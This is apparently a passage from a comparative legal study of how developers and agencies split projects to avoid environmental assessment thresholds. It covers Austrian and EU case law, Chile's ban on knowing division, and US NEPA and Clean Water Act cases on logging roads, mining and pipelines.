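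Developers had found the weakness in the minimum share within two years of the Act. Shopping City Seiersberg, just outside Graz, had 1,450 parking spaces. The threshold for a shopping centre was 1,000 spaces, so an extension of 250 would have reached the minimum share. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2006/3/29 2004/04/0129* (2006) describes how the companies involved added 2,092 spaces between April 2002 and February 2004 in twelve filings, none for more than 249.

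| Where | Filings | Spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the centre's building plots | 249 and 249 | 498 |
| Land to the north | Six of 187 and one of 34 | 1,156 |
| Land to the south | Two of 187 and one of 64 | 438 |

The eight companies that owned the land had the same address in Vienna, the same parent and almost always the same managing directors, and the same mortgages covered all eight properties. On paper, the land to the north and south had a different use, because a haulage company had a permit to store containers there. The haulage company notified the district authority that it would use the yard for parking instead, and said the change would not affect emissions. It had never built essential parts of the container yard, but it had marked out parking bays, and there were shelters for shopping trolleys across the whole area.

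The environmental ombudsman of Styria, an official who represents environmental interests, had asked for an examination in January 2003. When the Umweltsenat, the appeal tribunal for these cases, asked the shopping centre companies why they had made so many filings, they said that the Act did not add up extensions below 25% and that they had used an option the law gave them. In July 2004 the tribunal held that they had split the project to avoid an assessment, added up all 2,092 spaces and ordered one.

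The companies appealed, arguing that the Act allowed them to use the minimum share repeatedly, and that even if it didn't, the first 249 spaces must be lawful because nobody could have seen an intention to evade in a single application. They also said the centre was four independent shopping centres, each with its own deliveries and building services.

In March 2006 the Administrative Court rejected the main arguments. It held that the buildings were one project, even if each could operate alone, because they were physically connected, shared road access and served one business purpose. Under the English factors, independent operation would have counted for the developers. The court also held that the minimum share was meant to spare small projects, and that splitting a large extension into several applications did not make it small. The authority could therefore consider the whole extension.

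The court did not need to say at which filing the splitting began, because it treated all 2,092 spaces as one extension. This approach works well once all the applications are known, but it gives little guidance to the official who receives the second application for 249 spaces and has to decide whether it is the last.

The developers nevertheless won the case. The tribunal had reasoned that an extension more than twice the threshold must be harmful, so it skipped the individual examination and ignored the developers' expert report on air pollution. The court found no basis for this in the Act or in European law and annulled the order. Three months later the tribunal dismissed the ombudsman's appeal about the 2,092 spaces as inadmissible for lack of sufficient legal interest in a ruling, according to the Umweltsenat's *TE Umse Bescheid 2006/6/22 US 5A/2004/2-70* (2006). The case ended without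 an order to assess the car park, although it had established the rule against dividing a project below the minimum share.

The Act now automatically requires an assessment for an extension of at least 100% of the threshold, which is roughly the rule the tribunal had tried to read into it. But the five-year sum doesn't apply to that provision. Read literally, the Act requires an assessment for one application for 2,092 spaces, but at most an individual examination for several applications that reach the same total. An authority can avoid this odd result by following the 2006 ruling and treating the pieces as a single extension.

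### An objective reason for the small pieces

The tribunal soon developed the Seiersberg ruling into a more usable test. In a case from June 2006, a developer applied for 513 extra parking spaces, reduced the number to 243 while the application was pending, and later asked for another 181. The two requests totalled 424 spaces, about four fifths of the original plan. The Umweltsenat's *RS Umse 2006/6/26 US 5B/2005/7-19* (2006) states that if there was no objective reason for filing this way except to avoid a longer procedure and extra conditions, the authority must disregard the minimum share and examine the effects of what the developer intended to build.

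A ski area benefited from the same test. The Umweltsenat's *RS Umse 2013/5/22 US 4B/2013/5-7* (2013) accepts that a resort may specialise in a particular clientele and adapt its facilities to that market year after year, and that this can be enough to show it isn't carrying out one large plan in parts. The tribunal also held that the five-year period limits what an authority adds up under the formula and is irrelevant to whether a developer is evading assessment. A developer therefore can't turn a single plan into two projects merely by waiting for the sixth year.

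This is a sensible test because it relies on things an outsider can check, such as a change in demand or a plan that shrank and then grew back. But it favours developers who can give a plausible explanation. Most businesses can find a commercial reason for expanding in stages, and the ski area could have given the same reason if it had planned every stage from the start.

In 2019 the Administrative Court did not treat a project slightly smaller than the main threshold as evasion (Ro 2018/04/0012, as summarised by the database gesetzefinden.at). Section 3(2) still applies to such a project, so the authority must examine it if it reaches the threshold together with its neighbours. The court distinguished this from dividing a project into pieces below the 25% minimum share, which removes the possibility of an examination.

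The distinction seems right, since a developer who builds 99 units instead of 105 really has built a smaller project. If there are no similar projects nearby, the project will escape examination, but so would any other project of 99 units.

### When the threshold is the problem

Three Austrian cases at the Court of Justice exposed weaknesses in the threshold that the total has to reach, so no aggregation rule can fix them.

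Salzburg airport built an additional terminal in 2003 and 2004. It then applied to build warehouses, hangars, parking and aircraft stands on roughly 210,000 m² of further land. Austrian law required an examination of airport changes only if they would add at least 20,000 aircraft movements a year. The tribunal thought this threshold was too high and applied the directive directly, requiring an assessment of both the terminal and the expansion.

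The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 21 March 2013* (2013), in case C-244/12, agreed that the threshold was unlawful because in practice it exempted every change to a small or medium-sized airport and took no account of the city next door. The Court left the Austrian judges to decide whether the terminal and the later expansion should be assessed as a whole. It also rejected the argument that a private company should not suffer for the state's mistake in setting the threshold. The airport, as the user of the land, had to bear the consequences if it needed an assessment.

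An aggregation rule would have done little good in Salzburg, because the threshold was based on the number of flights. Hangars and car parks can cover a lot of land and bring more road traffic, but add few flights even when combined.

Gas drilling at Straßwalchen, near Salzburg, raised the question of which projects should count towards the total. In 2011 a company got permission to drill an exploratory well up to 4,150 metres deep without an environmental assessment. The municipality and 59 other parties challenged the permit. The municipality already had about 30 wells, but Austrian law applied its extraction thresholds to each well separately. The challengers pointed out that a company could extract almost unlimited gas without an assessment if it drilled enough wells.

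The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 11 February 2015* (2015), in case C-531/13, held that exploratory drilling was not commercial extraction under Annex I, so it did not decide whether counting by well was lawful. But the well was a deep drilling under Annex II, and the authority had to consider whether other projects could make its effects worse. The authority could not limit that assessment to projects within the municipality or, where the law does not specify otherwise, to projects of the same kind.

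That last point is a problem for Austria's formula, which still counts only similar projects. A gas well and a pipeline might harm the same groundwater, but there is no common unit for adding them together. An authority can use the formula to find some cumulative effects quickly, but the Court's reasoning suggests that it shouldn't assume it has found them all. Austrian judges have kept the point about boundaries, and a headnote from March 2025 on gesetzefinden.at repeats it.

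In June 2015 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2015) annulled the drilling permit because the ministry had never examined the combined effects. The company had finished drilling about two years earlier.

The last of the three cases concerned a plan to replace the InterContinental hotel in Vienna, in the core of a World Heritage Site, with a complex containing a hotel, flats, offices and an ice rink. Urban development projects needed an assessment only if they covered at least 15 hectares and had more than 150,000 m² of floor space. The hotel scheme had 89,000 m² of floor space, more than half the threshold, but covered only 1.55 hectares, about a tenth of the required area.

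In 2018 the provincial government decided that the scheme needed no assessment. According to the CJEU's *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2023), case C-575/21, the government also refused to consider cumulation with other projects because the scheme was below the minimum share. The scheme must have fallen short on land area, since its floor space was about 59% of the floor-space threshold. A tower in a dense city could therefore be excluded from cumulative assessment because it covers little land, even if its floor space exceeds the minimum share.

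The rules for urban development were also weaker than the ordinary formula. The authority added only capacity approved in the past five years, and an urban development no longer counted as one after completion. The Vienna judge asked the Court of Justice whether these limits and the 25% share were compatible with the directive.

The Court's main answer concerned Austria's size thresholds. According to the CJEU press release *The requirement to carry out an environmental impact assessment* (2023), the thresholds were so high that most urban projects in a city with limited space were exempt in advance, and this project's location was particularly relevant. The press release reports no ruling on the 25% share or the five-year period, and both remain in the Act. Courthouse News reported that Austria had told the Court it was already working on amendments to its size rules.

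The Court also held that an authority may not issue building permits for parts of a larger urban development before it has finished the screening or any required assessment. Otherwise a developer could start on the first building while officials were still deciding whether to examine the whole development. Austria's Act already forbids permits during an examination, but the Court made clear that the ban also covers a permit for only one part.

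### Chile's ban on knowing division

Article 11 bis of Chile's general environmental law, Law 19.300, forbids developers to knowingly divide a project in order to avoid the assessment system or change the type of assessment. Chile has both a full study and a simpler declaration, so a developer might split a project to replace one study with several declarations. The environmental enforcement agency decides whether a developer has broken the rule, after a report from the assessment service, and can require the developer to submit the project properly. The ban does not apply if the developer proves that it will carry out the project in stages.

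The two approaches catch different projects. Here is how each would probably treat four of the cases from Austria, Ireland and England, with the Austrian formula applied on its figures alone.

| Case | Chile's ban | Austria's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Seiersberg's 2,092 parking spaces | Caught, since the companies admitted using the minimum share deliberately | Missed, since every filing was below 25% |
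| Neighbouring Irish peat sites of 49 ha, with different owners | Missed, unless the owners had a common plan | Caught |
| 59 clearings in the Burren | Missed, for the same reason | Mostly missed, since the average site was about 4% of the threshold |
| The Tewkesbury bridge and its housing | Missed, since the council was hurrying to get a grant | Missed, since a bridge and houses are not similar projects |

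Austria wrote its formula in response to the Irish judgment, yet the formula would not have counted the average clearing in the Burren. A minimum share excludes damage made up of many small clearings. The minimum would have had to be below 4% to include the average one, and at that level it would exempt hardly any projects.

A developer can't get around a ban on knowing division by making each project smaller, and the ban doesn't affect neighbouring developers whose projects are truly separate. But somebody has to prove what the developer knew, and few will explain themselves as openly as the companies in Seiersberg did. The exception for staged projects is also a problem, because almost any large project can be built in stages. The exception makes sense if the developer discloses all the stages at the start and the authority considers them together. Otherwise, it could protect the splitting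 that the ban is meant to prevent.

Arithmetic is the better first test because it is easy to apply, covers everyone and doesn't require the authority to accuse anyone. Austria has still had to add a test of purpose for the smallest projects, where the arithmetic no longer works. Austria's purpose test is easier to use than Chile's because the authority looks for an objective reason for the small pieces and doesn't have to prove intent.

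Changing the formula could reduce the need for that test. The authority could compare the minimum share with the total that the same developer, including its subsidiaries, had added nearby in the past five years. In the example with a neighbour of 70 units, the second application for 20 would then count as 40 and lead to an examination. At Seiersberg, the five-year total would have passed the minimum share at the second filing, when it reached 498 spaces. A small shop would still be exempt. The authority would need to know who owned each company, and at Seiersberg it would have had to find the connection between a shopping centre and a haulier's container yard.

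## A logging road in Idaho and the US test for connected actions

Austria's formula is based on size, and the developer's reasons matter only where the calculation doesn't work. American law relies little on calculation, so when an agency divides its plans, judges mostly ask whether one part makes sense without the other. The leading case, Thomas v. Peterson, was about a gravel road in Idaho.

### The road into Jersey Jack

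In February 1981, the US Forest Service approved the road into the Jersey Jack area of the Nezperce National Forest, a roadless area beside the Salmon River between two protected wildernesses. Congress had left the area out of both wildernesses, and the Forest Service intended to sell timber there. Judge Callister's 1984 trial court ruling in *Thomas v. Peterson* describes a plan for 14.2 miles of new single-lane road and 1.18 miles of rebuilt road.

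The agency wrote a short environmental assessment of the road alone and found no significant impact. By the end of June 1982 it had also assessed three timber sales, each separately, and reached the same finding each time, so it never wrote a full impact statement. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomas v. Peterson* (Sneed, 1985), none of these assessments considered the combined effects of the sales, or of the sales and the road.

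A wider study should have come before the road. In 1974 the Forest Service published a full statement on logging across the forest, which left the details to later plans for each area. It promised not to develop roadless land until those plans were ready. The agency completed ten of them, but none for Jersey Jack, and then switched to a single plan for the whole forest, which was still unfinished when the case reached the appeals court.

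Ranchers, outfitters, hunters and conservation groups sued. They pointed out that the road assessment itself estimated a harvest of 80 million board feet, enough for about 32,000 truck trips. The Forest Service said that the road had multiple uses and that it would assess each timber sale in turn. Judge Callister agreed that studying all the sales at this stage would mean "needless speculation". He thought the estimate was only a forecast of traffic and saw no firm plans behind it.

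In February 1985 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that part of the ruling. The court reasoned that nobody could log the area until there was a road, and that the road "would not be built but for the contemplated timber sales", as quoted in AASHTO's *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case summary from the association of state highway officials. The agency's regional forester had written that the next sales depended on finishing parts of the road early.

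The court also rejected the argument that the timber sales were too speculative to study. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), it reasoned that sales certain enough to justify building a road were certain enough to study, and that the agency had already assessed three of them. This is the most persuasive part of the judgment, because the Forest Service relied on the timber to justify the road but called it uncertain when describing the harm. Tewkesbury's council later did much the same with its housing.

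The agency also could not build the road first and study the combined effects when it planned each sale, because the finished road would have given it a strong reason to sell the timber whatever a later study found. The court required a full statement on the road and the sales together before the agency could approve the road. It also held that construction should stop until the agency had studied the risk to grey wolves, which may have lived in the area. This ruling could still affect the road and the logging, whereas the judges in Madrid had annulled approvals for tunnels that drivers were already using.

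### The 1978 rules

The Ninth Circuit was applying rules that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued in 1978 and has since rescinded. In the article *Thomas v. Peterson*, Hapke (1985), a lawyer at the Forest Service's parent department, describes the case as the first appeals court ruling to interpret the rules' provisions on connected actions and cumulative effects.

Section 1508.25 told agencies which actions to cover in a single statement. The most important were connected actions, which took three forms.

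| An action is connected to another if it... | The Jersey Jack road and timber sales |
|---|---|
| Automatically triggers the other, which may need a full statement | Probably not, since the Forest Service could have built the road and cancelled the sales |
| Cannot or will not proceed unless the other comes first or at the same time | Yes, since loggers needed the road to reach the timber |
| Is an interdependent part of a larger action and depends on it for its justification | Yes, since the logging justified the road |

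An agency also had to cover cumulative actions in one statement. These are proposals whose combined effects would be significant, even if none depends on another. Two unrelated mines draining into one river might qualify. Similar actions, which share features such as timing or location, belonged in one statement only if that was the best way to study them.

Under section 1508.27(b)(7), an agency could not avoid a finding of significance "by terming an action temporary or by breaking it down into small component parts". This is close to the rule that the Court of Justice gave Ireland, except that it applied to an agency's individual decisions as well as its general policies. The section did not explain how to recognise the components of a single action, so the definition of connected actions was very important.

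In *Save the Yaak Committee v. Block* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1988), a case about another logging road, the Ninth Circuit held that even a short assessment must cover connected actions, whether or not the project's impact is significant. The agency therefore combines the actions before judging their significance, just as an Austrian official adds up parking spaces before comparing the total with the threshold.

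### Kleppe and the limit to actual proposals

The Supreme Court had already limited how far ahead an agency must look. In Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976), environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to write a single impact statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, which include parts of Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas. The department had studied the region but had no plan for developing it as a whole. The Court held that the department did not have to write a regional statement because it had not made a regional proposal. An agency had to cover the projects it was proposing but could leave out those it was only contemplating.

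Kleppe also helped the opponents of splitting, because the Court said an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region. But the Court left agencies wide discretion over which proposals to group. Sneed cited the case for both that discretion and its limits.

Limiting review to actual proposals makes sense for a coalfield, where nobody knows which mines companies will want to open. But it is a weak safeguard against splitting, because an agency can influence when a proposal becomes official. At Jersey Jack, the forest supervisor approved the road in February 1981, before the agency had assessed any sales. The chief of the Forest Service upheld the decision on 24 November, one day after the agency approved the first sale. By the time the opponents sued the following June, the agency had assessed three sales. The number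 of sales pending alongside the road depends heavily on which of these dates a judge chooses.

The 1978 rules were meant to prevent this by defining a proposal according to what the agency was doing. A proposal existed, "in fact as well as by agency declaration", once an agency had a goal, was actively preparing to choose between ways of achieving it, and could meaningfully evaluate the effects. Callister quoted that definition in full but still found that the agency had proposed only a road. The appeals court reached the opposite result by considering the road's purpose.

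### Independent utility

Judges had faced similar questions about highways since the early 1970s. States built long roads in sections, and NEPA covered only those with federal involvement, so a state could avoid federal review by paying for a controversial section itself. *Patterson v. Exon* (1976), a federal district court case in Nebraska, concerned a 4.1-mile project that would cross a fish hatchery. The state did not intend to seek federal money for at least that part. Its roads department found no significant environmental effect, but federal highway officials at first recommended rejecting the finding, partly because they thought the state was dividing the project to avoid a thorough assessment.

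But every road joins another, and no agency could review the entire interstate network in one document. Courts and highway officials settled on a test of independent utility, meaning that a section would be worth building even if nobody built the rest. They also expected a section to have sensible end points and not to dictate the choices for the next one. Guidance from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives the example of a congested road leading out of a growing city. The state could widen the stretch nearest the city as a separate project if, among other conditions, that stretch met an identified need of its own.

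Under this test, an authority can assess a 4 km bypass around a village without also assessing the 200 km road it belongs to. The European cases left open how to handle such a bypass. But the test would probably also have let Spain assess its 13.2 km of railway separately, since the second track was useful by itself. Environmental Law Reporter's *Lange v. Brinegar* (1980) reports that the Ninth Circuit let officials review an interstate highway in Washington State in sections, five years before it ruled on Jersey Jack.

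Courts have applied the test in different ways. Environmental Law Reporter (1994) summarises a federal magistrate's ruling on an air force training range for a unit of about 70 aircraft. The magistrate contrasted a subjective version of independent utility used by the appeals court in New York with the Ninth Circuit's objective one, and held that nobody would have proposed the range without the aircraft. The Ninth Circuit's version may not be fully objective, since it depends on what an agency would have done in other circumstances, but in practice the evidence comes mostly from the agency's own documents.

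In Save the Yaak, the Ninth Circuit examined the same six kinds of evidence that it had used for Jersey Jack:

- how the agency characterised the road
- the purpose it gave in the environmental assessment
- why it rejected the option of doing nothing
- whether its cost-benefit analysis counted anything except timber
- whether any other benefits would justify the road
- whether it scheduled the construction to match the timber contracts

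An outsider can check most of these without guessing anyone's motives, but the list works best when officials have been candid in writing.

### If the road also served a town

The Jersey Jack road fails the test of independent utility because its justification was logging. The answer would be less obvious if the road also led to a town. Suppose it cost $10 million and its benefits came from a mix of timber and better access for the town.

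| | Timber only | Mostly the town | The town and timber equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from timber | $12 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Benefit to the town | None | $12 million | $6 million |
| Is the road worth building without the timber sales? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the sales proceed without the road? | No | No | No |
| Does the road have independent utility? | No | Yes | No |

The two tests can give different answers when the road mostly benefits the town. Read literally, the 1978 definition still connects the road and the sales, because the loggers cannot start without the road. Under the independent utility test, the agency may review the road separately, since it would build the road anyway. Save the Yaak supports the independent utility test, because the court would have given weight to other benefits if they had been enough to justify the work. English judges reached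 a similar result over the Grantham bypass.

The agency reviewing the town's road would still have to consider the timber sales as part of the road's cumulative impact if they were reasonably foreseeable. Under Kleppe, it should also consider the sales together with the road, even if the road has independent utility, but only if both were pending at the same time and would affect the same river.

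If the road benefits the town and the timber equally, it needs both benefits to justify its cost, so it has no independent utility. This may have been roughly true in Idaho. The opponents also argued that the road was unlawful because it would cost more than the timber was worth. The court rejected this argument because the Forest Service could reasonably count other benefits when deciding whether a road was economical. But those other benefits make a road independent of the logging only if they justify its cost by themselves.

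The Yaak River Road in Montana was a real example of a road with several uses. It already ran about 70 miles between two highways, and the Forest Service was rebuilding it in five sections, with double-lane paving on at least part of the route. The agency wanted to remove beetle-infested pine and expected to harvest 229 million board feet over 20 years. It argued that the road would also benefit other users, such as visitors. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1986), the trial judge found that the road and the timber sales were not connected, and observed that the agency could not have chosen to have no road.

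The Ninth Circuit disagreed because it considered what the rebuilding was for. People could use the existing road without the logging, but the Forest Service had not shown that anyone except the loggers needed the better one. Similarly, if one lane is enough for the invented town's residents and the second is for log trucks, the second lane depends on the timber even though the road does not. Without this distinction, an agency could add a small public benefit to a large logging road and call the whole road independent.

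The test still relies on estimates from the agency that wants to build. If an official values the town's access at $12 million instead of $6 million, the answer changes. It is also easy to find some use for part of a network, which has made independent utility particularly contentious for pipelines.

### Drilling for a year, and three years of reseeding

Most American cases are about whether the combined effects are significant, but a more recent one depended on a fixed limit. *Friends of the Inyo v. USFS* (Desai and Bumatay 2024), a Ninth Circuit ruling with a majority opinion and a dissent, concerns KORE Mining's plan to explore for minerals in California's Inyo National Forest. KORE wanted to build 12 temporary pads and drill up to three holes on each, some more than 1,400 feet deep. The pads and access roads would disturb about 0.82 acres. Opponents feared harm to a rare sage grouse nearby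 and to an endangered fish that depends on groundwater.

In July 2020 the Forest Service told KORE that the project needed an environmental assessment. The company objected and asked for a quicker timeline. That November the agency replied that it was trying to "fit the project into" a categorical exclusion, the lowest level of review. It chose an exclusion for mineral investigations that last a year or less.

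More than 1,500 people commented on the plan. Some of them pointed out that restoring the site would take up to three years, which made the project too long for the one-year exclusion. The Forest Service responded by adding another exclusion, for improving wildlife habitat, to cover the later monitoring and reseeding. It kept the drilling and initial restoration under the one-year exclusion. In an early draft of its decision, the Forest Service had described the later work as part of the support for mineral exploration, but in the final version it said the work was not.

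The court ruled two to one against the agency. Desai, writing for the majority, first held that the drilling and restoration were a single proposed action. Forest Service rules required a mining company to include restoration in its plan of operations, and both the company and the agency had presented the work to the public as one project. The exclusion rule covered a proposed action "within a category", in the singular, and neither exclusion covered all of KORE's project.

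The majority also reasoned that the limits on exclusions would mean little if an agency could cover each piece of a large project with a different exclusion. One exclusion allowed special uses of less than 20 acres, and another allowed up to two miles of road construction. The trial judge had seen the same danger, and had imagined a mine exploration with separate exclusions for moving buildings, felling trees, replacing a bridge and diverting a stream. He had still upheld the agency's decision.

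Bumatay dissented. He found the wording difficult and would not have decided what it meant. He noted that in 2019 the Forest Service had proposed letting officials rely on "one or more" categories but had never adopted the change, which suggested that it doubted its existing power to do so. He thought any mistake was harmless, because the agency had studied wildlife, water and cultural sites and found no significant effect. Neither phase would do significant harm, so, as the trial judge had reasoned, the two together would not either.

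The majority answered that an exclusion covers actions that *normally* have no significant effect. Each use of an exclusion therefore carries a small risk, and nobody had studied how those risks combine. This reasoning is right as a general rule, and it also explains why 59 small clearings in the Burren could do serious damage. But the dissent has a point about this project, since it is hard to see how pulling weeds and planting seeds would make the drilling more harmful.

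The result is also awkward because the time limit counted the restoration along with the drilling. A company could exceed the limit by spending longer restoring the land, which the limit was not meant to prevent. The Forest Service could have avoided this by changing the rule so that the one-year limit applied only to the drilling, but it kept the rule and divided the project instead.

This makes the case the closest American parallel to splitting a project to stay under a European threshold. The project exceeded a fixed limit, and the agency split it at twelve months so that the first part would fit, much as a developer might split a road at 4.9 km. But here the agency rather than a developer made the split, and did so openly in a single decision. It also needed a different exclusion for the remainder.

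A company that split its own project might be harder to stop. The trial judge had also asked whether the agency could keep an exploration going indefinitely by approving a new six-month project every six months. The majority quoted this as an absurd result, but its ban on combining exclusions would not prevent it, because each project would fit within one exclusion. Opponents would have to show that the projects were really one action, or were connected. That is difficult with exploration, because the company learns from the first holes whether to continue, so they are worth drilling even if there is never a second season. Opponents would need evidence like KORE's plan of operations, in which the company itself described both phases as one project.

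## American pipelines approved in pieces

A pipeline company upgrading its line in stages can say, like a mining company after one season of drilling, that it does not know whether it will do more. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this uncertainty did not justify reviewing four connected upgrades separately. A year later it allowed a 593-mile oil pipeline to operate although no agency had studied the environmental effects of the whole line. The main difference between the cases was how much of each pipeline needed federal approval.

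### Four upgrades to one gas line

The 300 Line carries natural gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. Its eastern part, built in the 1950s, was originally all 24-inch pipe. Between 2010 and 2013 the owner, Tennessee Gas, laid almost 200 miles of 30-inch pipe beside it in four projects. Interstate gas pipelines need a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), so FERC had to review every mile, but it reviewed each project separately. For the third, the Northeast Project, it wrote a short environmental assessment and found no significant impact.

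| Project | New pipe | Status while FERC reviewed the Northeast Project |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | About 130 miles | Under construction until November 2011 |
| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | 6.8 miles | Also under review for the first six months |
| Northeast Project | 40 miles | Under review from March 2011 to May 2012 |
| MPP Project | 7.9 miles | Also under review for the last six months |

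Environmental groups said that the Northeast Project alone had cleared 265 acres of forest, and that the four projects together had permanently deforested 628 acres. Judges Edwards, Brown and Silberman ruled for the groups in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). The majority held that the projects' physical, functional and financial links made them connected actions, which FERC should have reviewed together.

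The four projects were clearly linked physically. The new pipe has no branches, so gas that enters at one end passes through all four. The court contrasted the pipeline with a highway near Washington that it had earlier allowed officials to widen as a separate project. Drivers join and leave a road network at many points, so a section of highway can be useful by itself, unlike a section of this pipe.

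FERC argued that each project was useful because it added capacity, which Tennessee Gas had sold under separate contracts. The court replied that, by that reasoning, the company could have divided the line into hundred-yard segments, as long as it found buyers for the capacity each one added. No customer took gas from the Northeast Project's own stretch of pipe, and the project worked only as part of the line.

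The financial link is clearest in the capacity figures. The first project added 350,000 dekatherms a day with 130 miles of pipe (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas), while the third, the Northeast Project, added 636,000 with only 40 miles. The Northeast Project added about six times as much capacity per mile because it filled gaps that the first project had left. FERC stated in its order that the first project had made the third's capacity much cheaper, and the company used the costs of both to calculate its rates.

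Timing mattered as much as any of these links. Tennessee Gas said it had not known when it began the first project that a series of upgrades would follow, and the court accepted that this might be true. But when FERC reviewed the Northeast Project, one of the others was under construction and the other two were up for approval. The court added that if the first project had been in service for ten years, the gap would have supported treating the projects as independent.

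This approach works well when a developer has not planned its projects in advance. The opponents did not have to prove that Tennessee Gas had a secret plan in 2010, and they did not lose for failing to predict the later projects. But the company had finished all four projects by 2013, a year before the judgment. Judge Brown, who agreed with the result but not with this part of the reasoning, pointed out that the judgment could in practice lead only to a better study of cumulative effects. Brown would have decided the case on cumulative effects alone.

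### Three upgrades to another

The D.C. Circuit soon distinguished later cases from the Tennessee Gas case. In Minisink, the company had not yet applied for the later project when FERC considered the earlier one. In Myersville, the projects did not depend on each other for their justification. Srinivasan (2018), in *City of Boston Delegation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, relied on both points to uphold separate reviews of three upgrades to the Algonquin gas pipeline, which runs from New Jersey to Massachusetts.

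FERC approved the first upgrade, a $972 million project, in March 2015. Algonquin applied for the second, Atlantic Bridge, that October. The company began preliminary talks on the third in November but withdrew from them in 2017, so FERC never had two of the applications before it at once. The projects also had different rates and start dates and mostly different customers, so the court accepted that each could stand alone commercially.

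Separate contracts had not been enough to justify separate reviews for Tennessee Gas, but that company had combined the costs of two projects in one rate. Algonquin kept its rates apart. A company's lawyers can arrange separate rates, and they can also wait to file the second application until the first certificate arrives. A seven-month gap was enough in Algonquin's case, although the court did not rely on the gap alone. Austria's formula for extensions, by comparison, covers the previous five years.

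The court's best argument for separate reviews was that Algonquin later cut Atlantic Bridge's planned capacity by nearly 40% and the length of pipe it would replace by 88%, so a joint study in 2015 would have greatly overstated the effects. Srinivasan thought later reviews could cover the combined effects once the plans were clearer, as the Atlantic Bridge assessment did for the third upgrade.

Splitting the review did little harm in this case, because the first upgrade's full impact statement had already considered Atlantic Bridge's effects. The reasoning is weaker when each stage gets only a short assessment, since the earlier pipe has already been built by the time the last stage is assessed. In Seven County, a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies, which makes opponents' task even harder.

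### Half an acre at a time

In the gas cases, the company decided how to divide the work, but under Nationwide Permit 12, the government's counting rule divides a pipeline automatically.

Under the Clean Water Act, anyone who puts soil or other fill into protected rivers, streams or wetlands needs a permit from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. Digging a pipeline trench through a stream usually requires one. A company can apply for an individual permit, which requires public notice and a study of the specific project, or use a general permit, which approves a type of activity in advance for up to five years. General permits may cover only activities whose environmental effects are minimal, both separately and cumulatively. They are also much faster to get. The Corps' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) gives average processing times of 55 days for a nationwide permit,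 which is a type of general permit, and 253 days for a standard individual permit.

The 2012 version of Nationwide Permit 12 covered pipelines, cables and other utility lines, as long as each "single and complete project" destroyed no more than half an acre of protected waters. The Corps defined this as everything that one developer, or an association of developers, proposed or built. That would be a fairly good rule against splitting, and would probably have caught the companies behind the Seiersberg car park. But for pipelines and other linear projects, the Corps counted each waterway crossing as its own project if it was "separate and distant" from the others.

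Two oil pipelines show how much this matters. The Gulf Coast Pipeline, the southern section of the Keystone XL project, is 485 miles long (Bacharach, 2015, *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Bostick*). It has 2,227 crossings, according to midpage's *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Bostick*, which summarizes an earlier ruling in the case. The other pipeline, Flanagan South, runs from Illinois to Oklahoma.

| | Gulf Coast | Flanagan South |
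|---|---|---|
| Length | 485 miles | 593 miles |
| Water crossings | 2,227 | 1,950 |
| Average distance per crossing | 0.22 miles | 0.30 miles |
| Permitted loss if the pipeline is one project | 0.5 acres | 0.5 acres |
| Permitted loss if every crossing is a project | 1,113.5 acres | 975 acres |

The last row is only a theoretical maximum. The Corps calculated that the Gulf Coast Pipeline would destroy 0.63 acres of wetlands in total, and the company, TransCanada, had to pay for wetland restoration elsewhere to make up for it. Bacharach relied on this figure in holding that the counting rule was reasonable.

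But 0.63 acres is still over the half-acre limit. If the Corps had counted the pipeline as one project, TransCanada would have needed another kind of permit or a design that destroyed slightly less wetland. The choice of unit therefore determined which procedure applied, even though the loss was small. Another pipeline could destroy much more wetland under the same rule. A company that filled a tenth of an acre at each of 2,000 crossings would destroy 200 acres and stay well within the limit at each one.

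As a partial safeguard, the Corps's local engineers can demand an individual permit if they think the combined effects are more than minimal. A numerical limit on the total would be easier to enforce. A commenter on the 2012 permit proposed applying the half-acre limit to the whole line, which seems too strict for a 500-mile pipeline. A second limit of, say, five acres for the whole line would have allowed the Gulf Coast Pipeline and stopped the pipeline that destroyed 200 acres.

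### The miles without a federal permit

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged both pipelines in court. On Flanagan South, it argued that the entire project had needed the federal approvals to go ahead, so some agency had to study all of it. A similar argument succeeded over the logging road in Idaho, which the Forest Service would not have built without the timber sales. Enbridge, the pipeline company, likewise could not complete its line without crossing the water.

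Pillard and Brown (2015), in *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, rejected the claim. The crossings totaled 13.7 miles, averaging about 37 feet each. Federal agencies had granted rights of way across another 13.6 miles of federal and tribal land. Together these made up less than 5% of the route, and almost all the rest was private land. A gas pipeline needs a federal certificate for its full length, but no federal law requires one for an oil pipeline within the United States.

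Pillard, writing for the court, agreed that Flanagan South was a single project, connected physically, functionally and financially. But the rule on connected actions prevents the government from dividing up its own decisions, without turning private construction into a government decision. The Forest Service had controlled both the road and the timber in Idaho, and FERC had controlled all four upgrades to the 300 Line.

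This is convincing as a reading of the law. NEPA governs federal agencies, and Congress had chosen not to license domestic oil pipelines. It would be odd if the Corps' power to refuse a 37-foot stream crossing made it responsible for approving 593 miles of pipe.

But it leaves out a great deal. Flanagan South crosses about 85 miles of forest with a permanent right of way 50 feet wide, which alone covers roughly 515 acres. Much of the route runs beside an older pipeline, which would have reduced the damage. The Corps told the court that companies had built about 180 oil pipelines, mainly over private land, without any study of the whole line.

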